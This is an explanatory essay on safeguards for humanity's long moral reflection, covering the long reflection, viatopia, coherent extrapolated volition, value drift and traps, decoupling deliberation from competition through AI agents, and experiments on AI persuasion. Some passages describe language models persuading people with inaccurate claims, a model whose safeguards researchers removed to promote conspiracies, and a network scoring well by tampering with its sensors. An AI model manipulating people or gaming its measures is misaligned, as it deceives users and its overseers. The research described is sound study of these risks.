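# Safeguards for Keeping Prolonged Moral Reflection on Track

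## What prolonged reflection is and how it can go wrong

Prolonged moral reflection is a proposed stage of history in which humanity would spend a very long time working out what is worth valuing before taking irreversible steps, such as settling other galaxies or building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. Supporters think that present moral views probably contain serious errors, as the views of past centuries did, and that coming technology could make such errors permanent. But a civilization could reflect for ten thousand years, reach dreadful conclusions, and still be satisfied with them, so several philosophers and AI researchers have proposed safeguards for the process itself.

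### The long reflection, viatopia and CEV

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the idea its best-known form, the long reflection, in the 2020 book *The Precipice*. According to the excerpts in *What is existential security*, Ord's strategy for humanity has three phases. People first reach existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. They then reflect, and only afterwards try to achieve humanity's potential. In a passage in *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord says the second phase aims for a final answer about which kind of future would be best. That may be the true answer, if moral questions have true answers, or else the one people would converge on under ideal reflection. If reason cannot settle some disputes, Ord would look for the future that best reconciles the remaining views.

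Ord's guess in the book was "centuries (or more)". The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research center, wrote of perhaps tens of thousands of years, possibly aided by improved cognitive ability, in a research agenda quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). The philosopher William MacAskill, who has also promoted the idea, once suggested perhaps a million years, according to EA Forum's *Long reflection*. In later replies beneath Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord wrote that he would ideally allow thousands of years, and that delay would start to lose an appreciable share of the future at millions. He places the reflection before superintelligence. He would prefer to continue the messy process of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion that has produced moral progress so far, rather than set up a formal structure.

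Critics doubt that humanity could avoid major change for so long. The economist Robin Hanson, excerpted in Schubert's *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (2021), points out that small local choices often move together and within a few decades add up to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. Preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war. Ord replies that he never proposed to freeze everything, only to delay radical steps such as superintelligence or a spread through the galaxy. That answers the charge that he wants a universal ban, but Hanson's observation still applies. If people remain free to make ordinary choices, those choices will keep adding up to changes that nobody decided on, including changes in values.

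MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one example of a "viatopia", a state of the world in which society can guide itself toward near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. He introduced the word in *Better Futures* (2025) and developed the idea in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, the research organization where he works. A viatopia might have very little risk of catastrophe, many futures still open, and public deliberation in which better arguments win out over time. MacAskill contrasts this with aiming at a fixed utopia, which has a bad record, and with fixing urgent problems one by one, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he compared the task to the US Constitutional Convention. The founders of a viatopia would settle on a way of deliberating that leaves room for experiment,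 and would leave the outcome open. Unlike Ord, MacAskill is thinking mainly of the transition to superintelligence and the world after it.

In a third proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a powerful AI should predict the result of humanity's reflection and act on the prediction, so that people would not have to wait. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this would not help Fred by giving him box A. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same reasoning to values. The AI would model what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those predicted wishes agree, and hold back where the prediction became too scattered or contradictory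 to trust.

CEV is still exposed to the hazards of real reflection, because an accurate prediction of someone's reflection includes their mistakes. If Fred would fall for a demagogue in his third year of study, an accurate model of Fred would predict that he does. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this by suggesting that the AI could leave out social influences that people would not want it to count, but a person or procedure would still have to decide which influences those are.

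### Digital minds

Several safeguards depend on digital minds, which run as software and might be AI systems or detailed emulations of human brains. An operator can copy such a mind exactly, store it, restore it later, or edit it. Many copies could think at the same time. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that advanced AI would let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years, with different starting points and ways of thinking.

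A tyrant could use the same abilities. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and without outside interference the regime could have lasted indefinitely.

### Five ways for reflection to fail

Dai objects to the name "long reflection" because it suggests that people have only lacked the time to think. Dai thinks the deeper problem is that people are bad at philosophy, do not notice how bad they are, care a great deal about status, and are easy to manipulate. Ord largely agrees, but is encouraged by three thousand years of moral progress under conditions much worse than ours. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from people who could neither edit their own minds nor live forever. Modern people also judge the record by values it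 produced, so, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note, they will naturally find that history has moved toward modern values.

Value drift is a gradual change in values that nobody chose. It differs from learning in that the people concerned would not have endorsed the change beforehand. The Mormon Church defended polygamy as a defining practice until the US government put it under heavy pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons today disapprove of it. Even if the result is welcome, much of the change came from pressure, whereas in a process of reflection it should come from argument. Drift can also happen without outside pressure. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a partly random walk, in which two people who start at the same spot and head in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after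 a hundred miles. Even the order of a reading list could matter, because what people learn early frames what they learn later.

A trap, which works faster, is a bad value system so persuasive that merely considering it is likely to make a person adopt it permanently. For example, a creed might forbid its followers ever to examine another creed. Believers today break such rules out of curiosity or doubt, but with technology for controlling their own minds, they could obey perfectly. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such ideas to black holes because anyone who falls in cannot get out.

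Manipulation comes from someone who wants you to reach a particular conclusion, whereas a trap can arise without anyone designing it. A commenter on Dai's essay gives an example of manipulation. You are trying to factorize an enormous number and have found only two small factors, 2 and 7. Someone tells you a large factor you had missed, and you check it and rightly revise your answer. Then the same person hypnotizes you with a pocket watch, and you wake up convinced that the answer is 2 × 2. You thank them for the new information, because from the inside the hypnosis feels like the correction did. Subtler methods of manipulation include flattery, hero worship and philosophical arguments that merely sound plausible.

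People could also do the damage to themselves. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who chooses to become so certain of a belief that no later evidence could change it. A political extremist might do the same to prove loyalty to a party. Milder changes can be just as hard to undo if they remove the motive to undo them, as when someone chooses to want to obey a teacher and to want to keep wanting it. MacAskill expects the temptation to extend well beyond extremists, because communities might press their members to make themselves incapable of holding views the community abhors.

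The remaining failure is to stop inquiry too early. MacAskill describes how a dominant world power could do this on purpose. It writes a constitution, trains an AI to enforce it, and stores copies of that AI in many places. As the working versions learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution. Any mistake in the constitution then lasts as long as the civilization does. Inquiry can also end without a ruler planning it, when people grow overconfident and declare the great questions settled, or when parents who can choose their children's values give them their own. If moral progress depends on new generations seeing things afresh, parents who do this would end it.

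One of these failures can lead to another. A manipulator may build a trap, and someone who has drifted into fanaticism may complete the change by modifying themselves. A safeguard against one failure can also make another worse, and the clearest case involves traps.

### Why exploring widely conflicts with avoiding traps

A trap is a value system that is both viral and bad for a person. It is viral if merely considering it has a better than even chance of making the person adopt it permanently. Whether it is good or bad depends on how it compares with the value system the person would reach through a perfect process of reflection, one that an outside observer would judge to have never gone wrong. It is good if it is at least half as good as that value system, and bad if it is at most 1 percent as good.

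The thresholds leave a wide range of value systems between a trap and the ideal. A viral value system a tenth as good as the ideal does not count as a trap, although adopting it would forfeit nine tenths of what was possible. The risk of falling into a trap rises quickly with the number encountered. If the encounters are independent, a person who considers ten traps has less than one chance in a thousand of escaping them all.

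Reflection therefore has two conflicting aims. It should explore thoroughly, which could mean that within a billion years most people have considered at least one value system that is good for them. It should also avoid traps, which could mean that fewer than half of those people have considered one. Even this standard is lenient, since a process could expose four in ten of them to a trap, lose most of those exposed, and still pass. Exploration seems to require a duty to listen to anyone whose value system might be much better than yours, since otherwise people will settle on their final values too soon. But people who listen to everyone will eventually consider a trap.

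It is hard to guard against persuasive bad ideas by listening only to good ones, because the best ideas will probably be very persuasive too, insofar as truth is easier to argue for than falsehood. A filter would have to separate the good ideas from the bad before anyone had considered either. Some people have proposed trying to do this by screening arguments in advance.

The existence of traps is a conjecture. Christianity and Islam have spread to billions of people, partly through the appeal of their teachings and partly through power and wealth, yet plenty of people study both and convert to neither. No known doctrine comes near the threshold in the definition, but a future one might. Humans have tried out only a tiny part of all possible ideas, and a superintelligence could search the rest for whatever best converts simulated listeners. Defenses would improve too, and nobody can yet tell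 whether they would improve more than the traps. Ord expects traps to spread slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them during the reflection. That is plausible for ideologies that spread from person to person over decades, but much less so for an idea that an AI has refined over millions of simulated conversations.

### What "on track" can mean

All these definitions rely on a perfect process of reflection, and people disagree about what would make a process perfect. Moral realists hold that there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks. For them, reflection is on track when it brings people closer to those facts. Anti-realists deny that such facts exist, so they cannot measure progress by how close people are to them.

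MacAskill suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an anti-realist can speak of the preferences they would have after some ideal reflective process. This lets both sides take part in the same discussion, but the disagreement becomes one about what counts as "ideal". Moorhouse and MacAskill list some of the choices this involves: how a person should resolve contradictions among their own preferences, how much weight intuitions should carry against simple, general principles, and how far from their starting views they are willing to let the process take them. An anti-realist who doubts that morality has objectively correct answers has little reason to think that these questions have them, so the standard must be one that the reflecting person accepts.

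The factorization story fails here, as another commenter on Dai's essay objected. A number's factors don't depend on the procedure used to find them, so anyone can expose the hypnotist by multiplying 2 by 2. For an anti-realist, the goal is whatever the right procedure produces, so there is no similar way to check the result afterwards. People's acceptance of the result is not enough either, because the zealot with unshakeable certainty also accepts his.

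Realists can in principle check the results of reflection against moral facts, but they have no independent way to see those facts. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that if realism is true, the correct morality would probably strike most people as weird or even alien, so a strange conclusion is poor evidence that reflection has failed. Realists and anti-realists both have reason to rule out hypnosis, because it does not track the truth and hardly anyone would consent to it as a way of forming their values. They disagree about conclusions that people reach honestly but would once have hated. Suppose that after many years of earnest thought you can no longer justify giving your partner's interests more weight than a stranger's. A realist can count this as a discovery, while an anti-realist may call it drift if you would not have agreed at the outset to be led there.

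## Separating reflection from competition for power

People who stop to reflect may lose ground to people who do not. If one country spends a century on moral philosophy while another builds factories and weapons, the second will decide what happens, whatever the first has concluded. Rivalry also affects what people come to value. The AI researcher Paul Christiano worries that it pushes them to become good at winning fights, to take up whichever ideologies spread best, and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first. He proposes to "decouple" deliberation from competition, so that rivals would go on competing but would try to keep their rivalry from influencing their conclusions.

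### How decoupling would work

Christiano explains the idea with two rivals, Alice and Bob. They could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want. But the pause would have to cover economic growth as well as fighting, since a factory built today may be an advantage later. It would also immediately change the balance of power, because a side whose strength lies in AI or weapons would lose much of that strength by stopping. That side therefore has a reason to refuse. Christiano thinks a pause is uncertain and distant enough that people need something else in the meantime, though he does not dismiss it.

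Under decoupling, Alice gives an AI the job of earning money, defending her and bargaining for her, and Bob does the same. Both AIs must be aligned, in the sense that they try to do what their owners intend. The AIs compete at full speed while Alice and Bob think, talk and live recognizable lives, changing their own natures only slowly. Once Alice has a clearer idea of what she values, she tells her AI how to use the resources it has kept for her. Without AI, people can only partly separate reflection from competition. Alice could compete for thirty years and reflect in retirement, but competing for that long would have changed her.

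The plan fails if Alice's AI loses the competition for power while she is thinking. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano builds on an argument by Jessica Taylor to give a reason to expect that it need not lose. Suppose that an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the unaligned AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as that AI, so humanity should keep its 99 percent. The groups keep pace by copying the AI's successful strategies, and differ from it only in how they eventually use their influence.

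The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), lists ways the symmetry could break. His main example is a "locust" value system, whose holders want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn most of a new galaxy to travel 1 percent faster to the next. Alice would not do that, because she has other uses for the galaxy. She could bargain with an ordinary rival to prevent such waste, but not with locusts, because the waste is what they want. Other rivals might gain an advantage by caring less about whether their successors share their values, and so devoting no resources to preventing value drift.

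Carlsmith also mentions rivals who win because they do not stop to think. Suppose the quickest way to get rich is to run a billion digital workers who may be suffering. Alice has not yet decided how much their suffering would matter, so her AI should hold back. Bob's AI is under no such restriction and goes ahead. Delegating to an AI has let Alice think slowly, but she still falls behind Bob because of her uncertainty.

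The competition can also disrupt her deliberation. A commenter on Christiano's proposal noted that in a strange enough situation, an owner may have no definite intention for the AI to follow. If a rival offers Alice's AI a million distant stars in return for a promise never to create certain kinds of minds, the AI cannot tell whether to accept until Alice knows what she thinks of those minds. It has to interrupt her, and she has to answer by the rival's deadline. New technology would keep raising such questions, so owners would need either limits on the competition or a standing instruction to refuse any deal they could not later undo.

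### Agreeing before anyone knows who has won

Alice and Bob may also want to reach an agreement with each other, but Christiano sees a problem of timing. When they start talking, neither knows who will be stronger, so each would gladly promise to treat the other with respect. But if they talk at a comfortable pace, it could become obvious that one of them has nearly all the power before they have settled anything, and the winner would then have no selfish reason to make that promise.

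Suppose that Alice and Bob each have an even chance of ending up with everything, and that each values all the resources at 100 and half of them at 70. Before the contest, a promise to share equally is worth 70 to each, while the gamble is worth 50 on average, so both should promise. After Alice has won, sharing would take her from 100 down to 70. The early promise appeals to them because extra resources matter less to someone who already has plenty. A person who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with some favored thing values half the galaxies exactly half as much as all of them, and so would need another motive to promise, such as fairness or the wish to avoid a destructive fight.

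Christiano suggests that Alice and Bob rush only a minimal agreement, because a detailed settlement made in haste may be far from what slower talks would have produced. They might promise to avoid all news of the contest until they have negotiated properly. Or they might promise to divide the resources long after the contest is over, according to a detailed prediction of what they would have agreed to if they had never learned the result. Both versions need a way to hold the winner to the promise. If Alice wins, her AI will detect it even if she does not, so she and Bob would have to commit their AIs in advance, in a way neither could later cancel.

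His other remedy could work even if Alice and Bob missed the chance to agree early. After winning, Alice waits until technology has advanced a great deal and then simulates what Bob would have done if he had won. If she does this carefully enough, she cannot tell whether she really won or is in a simulation that a victorious Bob is running to decide how nicely to treat her. The simulated Bob is in the same position. The two can then negotiate without knowing who has the power, and Alice has a selfish reason to be generous, since her own fate may depend on it.

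Alice no longer has this reason if she is sure that Bob would never have run such a simulation. The remedy also requires the winner to choose to start it. Christiano calls these approaches "pretty weird" and admits that he has no real account of how to solve the problem, though he worries more about Alice and Bob manipulating each other when they talk.

### Whether people reason well without competition

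If decoupling worked perfectly, people would keep their resources however badly they thought. Christiano finds this scary, and describes some people who would benefit. One does not care what happens to her resources and never wants to consider the question. Another belongs to a community that argues so badly that its members keep getting facts wrong and reach insane conclusions about how to use their wealth. A third is merely careless, but given enough time will build a misaligned AI or go mad. In ordinary history, all of them would gradually lose out to more careful people. With capable AIs protecting their shares, they could devote enormous resources to projects that nobody really likes.

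Dai replied that the problem may go well beyond a few careless people, since perhaps hardly anyone knows how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. On Dai's account, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and raise their living standards. Because beliefs also serve as signals, they drift at random, as fashions in clothing do. Some groups happened on habits of thought that worked, and competition spread those habits. If competition stops, the drift will continue, and it is unclear what would correct it.

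The two also estimated how much bad deliberation will reduce the future's potential value. Dai expects it to lose more than half. Christiano guessed that 10 percent would be lost to mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10 percent to harder ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss but do little about most of the second. By his figures, giving up competition would sacrifice roughly 5 percent of the future's value, which may be worth accepting in order to reflect in peace, but by Dai's the loss could be much larger. Neither derived these numbers from data.

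Christiano sees little evidence that societies backslide permanently, and he notes that many scenarios of decline depend on violence and insecure property, which his version of decoupling would remove. Dai concedes that direct evidence of permanent decline is scarce, but describes severe backsliding in the present. For example, some of Dai's close acquaintances became certain that hacked voting machines had stolen the 2020 US presidential election. Such stories are weak evidence about life without competition, because they come from one of the most competitive societies in history, but they do suggest that competition does little to prevent backsliding.

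*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* compares a long reflection to Japan's policy of sakoku, which shut out most of the world for over two centuries. Its author knows of no great intellectual advance that came of it. The essay also suggests that universities, where success depends on the opinion of one's peers, are more prone to ideological fashion than firms, which lose money when they are wrong. It argues that without economic growth one person can gain only at another's expense, so people will put their effort into moral arguments for why they deserve a larger share. Its proposed solution is to reflect while growth and space settlement continue, but that brings back the danger that people will make irreversible choices before they have finished thinking.

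These comparisons concern knowledge of the world more than knowledge of right and wrong. A firm that misjudges its customers goes bankrupt, but an empire's success in growing rich on slave labor is no evidence about whether slavery is wrong. The essay answers that practical work trains people to follow an argument and accept unwelcome evidence, habits they can also use in ethics. That is plausible, but it makes competition at best an indirect check on moral error. Carlsmith adds that the success of liberal societies over the past hundred years is a small sample, and that other political arrangements might be more competitive and much worse.

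Competition for status would survive decoupling. Dai pointed out to Christiano that much of what people say in moral debate is meant to win allies by showing intelligence or loyalty. Even if an AI earned Alice's money for her, she would still want her friends' admiration. In a later comment, Dai called morality largely a status game, which people avoid discussing because admitting it would lower their own status. Dai doubts that a viatopia can work without a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of how to approach philosophical questions) that is so convincing that everyone accepts it.

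Christiano hopes to keep some of the discipline of competition without its drawbacks. Careful people could look for choices that would have made them lose in a more competitive world, and ask whether they still endorse those choices. Countries could get some feedback by competing to be the best place to live instead of fighting wars, although, as the Great Stagnation essay points out, a country can also become pleasant by living off its neighbors. For people who would not police themselves, Christiano considers restrictions that lapse once they have shown enough competence. He is especially inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible, because he thinks most of the avoidable losses would come from people locking in a poor view.

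### Would a stable world be a stifling one?

Decoupling requires less central control than a general pause, but it still needs some. Christiano expects strong global coordination before anyone settles other star systems. He estimates that each year of waiting would give up about a billionth of the future's value, so a thousand years would give up about a millionth. But anyone who waits alone may lose out to those who do not. He had imagined ordinary humans deliberating for ten years or perhaps a generation, but when questioned, he came to doubt they would get even that long. His best guess was that fast negotiations would come first, to protect people who wanted to think slowly.

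In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson thinks that coordination on this scale "really would deserve the name 'world government'". He also argues that the reflection might never end, because after centuries in which society allowed little except philosophical discussion, many people would regard a static world as proper and even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group of them could veto any proposal to stop. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) similarly asks why humanity would ever want to stop if it really could carry on a shared philosophical project for ten thousand years.

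In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that humanity could be secure with only "the bare minimum" of binding international constraints, enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. A commenter beneath *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* suggested a similar limit, under which society could permit changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that nobody could reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility is a matter of cost, and that if people are willing to pay enough, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. This is a good objection to a rule defined only by irreversibility. A treaty could instead name the particular steps that Ord wants to delay, and enforcing it would be a much smaller job than freezing society.

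Other commenters accepted that a long reflection might be somewhat dystopian but thought it better than the future in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where emulated human brains compete in a vast and largely unregulated economy. Hanson prefers that future to an endless reflection and says it contains a great deal he values. He also doubts that the constraints people chose after reflecting would improve on it. Part of this dispute is therefore about values, which evidence on feasibility can't settle. One supporter pointed out that people lived in nearly static societies for most of history, so a pause need not be unbearable. But if people accept stability so easily, Hanson has more reason to fear that they would never end the reflection. A fixed end date, with a strong consensus needed to extend the reflection and none needed to stop it, would at least remove the small group's veto.

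The commenter steven0461 makes nearly the opposite objection, that anyone able to protect a long reflection would not need one. To stabilize the world properly, an AI would have to block influences that corrupt people's thinking and allow those that improve it. An AI that could tell these apart would already understand human values well enough to calculate most of what the reflection was meant to find out. For example, someone might complain that it is unfair to have less influence merely because they hate posting on Facebook. Unless the AI corrects for such unfairness, the people who post most may end up deciding the future. But if it corrects for every case, people would just be acting out the AI's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) process.

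The objection is strongest against a guardian that supervises every influence. A guardian could prevent a nuclear war or an illegal superintelligence without a theory of what humanity would finally value. Even with subtler influences, recognizing a fault in a process is often easier than predicting its result, just as a referee can spot a foul without knowing which team would have won a fair match. People would also need some way to check an AI's calculated answer before they let it determine the whole future, and their own slower reflection might be the best check. Christiano allows that humanity may one day let an AI work out what people would want, but only after everyone is comfortable with the idea, many years after it first becomes possible.

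However, a limited guardian leaves much of the Facebook problem unsolved. It can stop a war but still do nothing about a gifted speaker who wins over half of humanity with bad arguments.

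## Limiting persuasion and exposure to dangerous arguments

Alice and Bob need to keep talking to each other, because each knows things the other does not, and people who deliberate entirely alone can lose touch with reality. But every conversation also gives each of them a chance to manipulate the other by leaving out inconvenient facts or playing on fears. Christiano points out that this brings the race back into deliberation. Whoever becomes smarter first can manipulate the other, so both have a reason to upgrade their minds faster than they would like, or to let an AI they do not yet trust do their thinking. Several proposals would therefore restrict who may persuade whom, what methods they may use, and which arguments people see.

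### How persuasive AI already is

Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. Conversation with AI can be much more persuasive. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months.

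For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by about 12 points compared with a control group. The team estimated that an AI combining every technique that increased persuasion could move people by 16 points on average, and those who had initially disagreed by 26. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 percent of the change.

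A team led by Hause Lin (2025) tested chatbots before real elections. The team randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. After three rounds of messages, support for the chatbot's candidate had risen by two or three points out of 100, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of that increase remained a month later. In Canada and Poland the shift was about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. The largest shift was among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* adds that people who knew little about politics were the easiest to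 persuade.

By 2026 AI was outperforming experts at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. AI beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win cash prizes. Coaching them on the AI's methods did not significantly improve their results. But when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the conversations that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that best moved people to act, for instance by signing a petition.

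Accuracy mattered surprisingly little to persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, 62 percent of claims by the same version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to argue with facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

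*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI persuades people toward and away from the truth. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on average. When it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points, so arguing for the truth had no clear advantage. After a second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims from the first, the misled participants' belief was 5.8 points below its starting level.

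None of this comes close to a trap, which would permanently convert more than half of the people who merely consider it. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, but these were ordinary policies and most of the average effect wore off. Nobody has tested what a thousand such conversations would do. New value systems might also resemble the psychedelics measure more than a presidential election, because few people would have firm views about them in advance. The results are already evidence against relying on people to notice false claims by themselves.

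### Keeping groups apart

The bluntest safeguard is for Alice's and Bob's communities to deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, before trying to learn from each other again. They could still trade and keep treaties. Separation protects each community from the other without anyone having to define manipulation, but it doesn't protect Alice's community from a demagogue within it. It also removes the outsiders most likely to notice Alice's mistakes, and groups of like-minded people tend to grow more extreme as they talk.

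Reuniting the communities may be harder than separating them. Bob's people may have decided while away to treat Alice's as opponents, and after centuries of undisturbed thought they may be extremely good at arguing. When they return claiming a great moral discovery, Alice cannot tell whether they want to share it or to convert her. Christiano thinks that if either side has turned hostile, honest negotiation may be very hard until both have reached the limits of technology. He suggests that the communities could share detailed histories of how they formed their views, or that each side could join new communities built for the purpose, whose origins everyone trusts. But a full history of Bob's community would include the arguments that convinced it, and Alice fears those arguments.

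A commenter on Christiano's proposal imagines small groups whose members trust one another and continue to think well, but cannot share their insights because outsiders are afraid to listen. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that highly effective persuasion could by itself divide humanity into isolated ideological groups that cooperate badly. A policy of separation might deliberately create the same division. Communities could reduce this risk by agreeing on the terms of reunion before they separate, while they still trust each other, and by continuing to exchange ordinary scientific results while apart.

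### Rules against manipulation

Groups that stay in contact could agree not to manipulate each other. In a comment on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Dai wrote that in a sane civilization, many people would already be working out which behaviors count as manipulation and how to enforce agreements against them, but that almost nobody is. Dai thinks solving this problem might let humanity avoid the worst losses from bad deliberation without first solving metaphilosophy.

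Defining manipulation is difficult. If it means moving someone away from the conclusion they would have reached alone, then a friend who tells you something you would never have discovered has manipulated you. A better test is whether the method would have worked for any conclusion. A hypnotist could convince you of a false factorization of a number as easily as a true one, whereas showing you that a factor divides the number works only if it does. Yet this test also counts against people's love of their home town, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. It also misses any dangerous argument whose power depends on what it claims.

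Narrower rules are easier to enforce, and researchers have tried some, such as requiring a model to say only true things. When Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect when promoting conspiracies fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when debunking them barely changed. In about 15 percent of the conversations, it failed to argue for the conspiracy and often argued against it. In the rest, it still misled some people by selecting true facts that suggested a false conclusion, which a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will miss. The rule would also cover less of a moral argument, where the disputed step is often not a factual claim.

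Another rule would limit the length and speed of an AI's messages. Hackenburg and colleagues matched the AI to the debaters' pace by making it write about 50 words per message and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one. Normally it sent almost 300 words in under a second. The limit cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12 and removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. Such a limit is attractive because nobody has to judge arguments to enforce it. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and the limit would hold back true arguments as much as false ones.

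Warnings have a similar drawback. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labeling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that ChatGPT is less persuasive when people suspect it of bias. In that study, ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics by defending the consensus of academic economists, so suspicion probably made people less willing to accept accurate information. A manipulator could exploit this by warning people that honest rivals are biased.

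Christiano also expects a political fight over any such rules. The rules would disadvantage people who can afford a lot of advertising and people whose positions sound best in a shouting match, so both groups have a reason to use their influence to block them while they still can. He suggests making agreements early if people begin to suspect that someone is manipulating the social contract to gain power.

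### Screening arguments before anyone reads them

A more ambitious proposal is to test arguments on simulated readers. An AI would simulate a person considering an argument and, if the person came to believe it, examine the simulated brain to find out why. The person might have followed steps that seemed sound to them, or some phrase or image might have exploited a flaw in their brain. The AI would block arguments of the second kind before real people saw them. The idea comes from research on mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to determine from a neural network's internals whether it scored well by doing its job or by some abnormal route, such as tampering with the sensors that measure its performance. Applying this to people would require AI that can simulate them faithfully and understand what is happening in their brains.

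Even a good screen would let some traps through. Suppose it catches 95 percent of traps and wrongly blocks 20 percent of good persuasive arguments, and people submit 10 traps and 50 good arguments. If its errors are independent, it has about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of stopping all ten traps, and so about a 40 percent chance of letting at least one through. It also blocks 10 of the 50 good arguments. Since each trap converts more than half of its readers, someone who reads everything the screen allows has at least a 22 percent chance of falling into one.

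A second screen of the same quality would help if the two failed independently and arguments had to pass both. The chance that a trap gets through would fall to about 2.5 percent, but readers would lose 18 good arguments instead of 10. Those losses matter less when several arguments support a good value system, because if there were three independent arguments for it, one screen would block all three less than 1 percent of the time.

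In practice the errors will probably not be independent. If a screen has a blind spot, every trap that exploits it will get through to everyone who relies on that screen. This is a correlated failure, in which many people or safeguards fail together because they share a cause. People who design traps will also look for blind spots. Even if the errors were independent, someone who submitted 60 different traps to the first screen would have a better than 95 percent chance of getting at least one through.

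steven0461's objection to a guardian of reflection also applies to the screen, because it must already distinguish good reasons from bad ones. Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist would call this change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. The screen has to either block the novel or allow it, so its designers must choose between these descriptions. They could not just list the legitimate ways to change one's mind, because they would have to foresee kinds of moral reasoning that nobody has used yet.

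The screen could avoid some of these judgments by blocking only the clearest exploits, such as a flashing pattern that would make people believe anything, and leaving the novel to human readers, but it would then miss subtler traps. Another suggestion is to test whether a change of mind is reversible by having the AI give the newly converted reader the best counterarguments and see whether they could still be persuaded to reconsider. This tests directly for the permanence that makes a trap so dangerous, and it needs no complete theory of good reasons. But people rightly hold some convictions firmly. An opponent of slavery might never change back either, so the test would also have to check whether the reader still understood and considered the objections.

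If the simulated readers are conscious, the tests could harm them too. At least one reader would have succumbed to each dangerous argument found through screening, and the operator would owe that reader a decent life, even if they had to be isolated from everyone outside.

### Learning about a value system without reading it

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one person convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose Bob is color-blind, and Alice wants to prove to him that two balls differ in color. Bob hides them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Alice tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would get twenty answers right in a row about once in a million attempts. Bob becomes convinced that the balls differ but still does not know which is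 which color.

Alice and Bob would first agree on a property that any good value system should have. Alice would then write down her own value system precisely, seal it cryptographically so that she could not alter it later, and prove that the sealed version has the property. Bob would learn only that it does, without seeing anything that might convert him.

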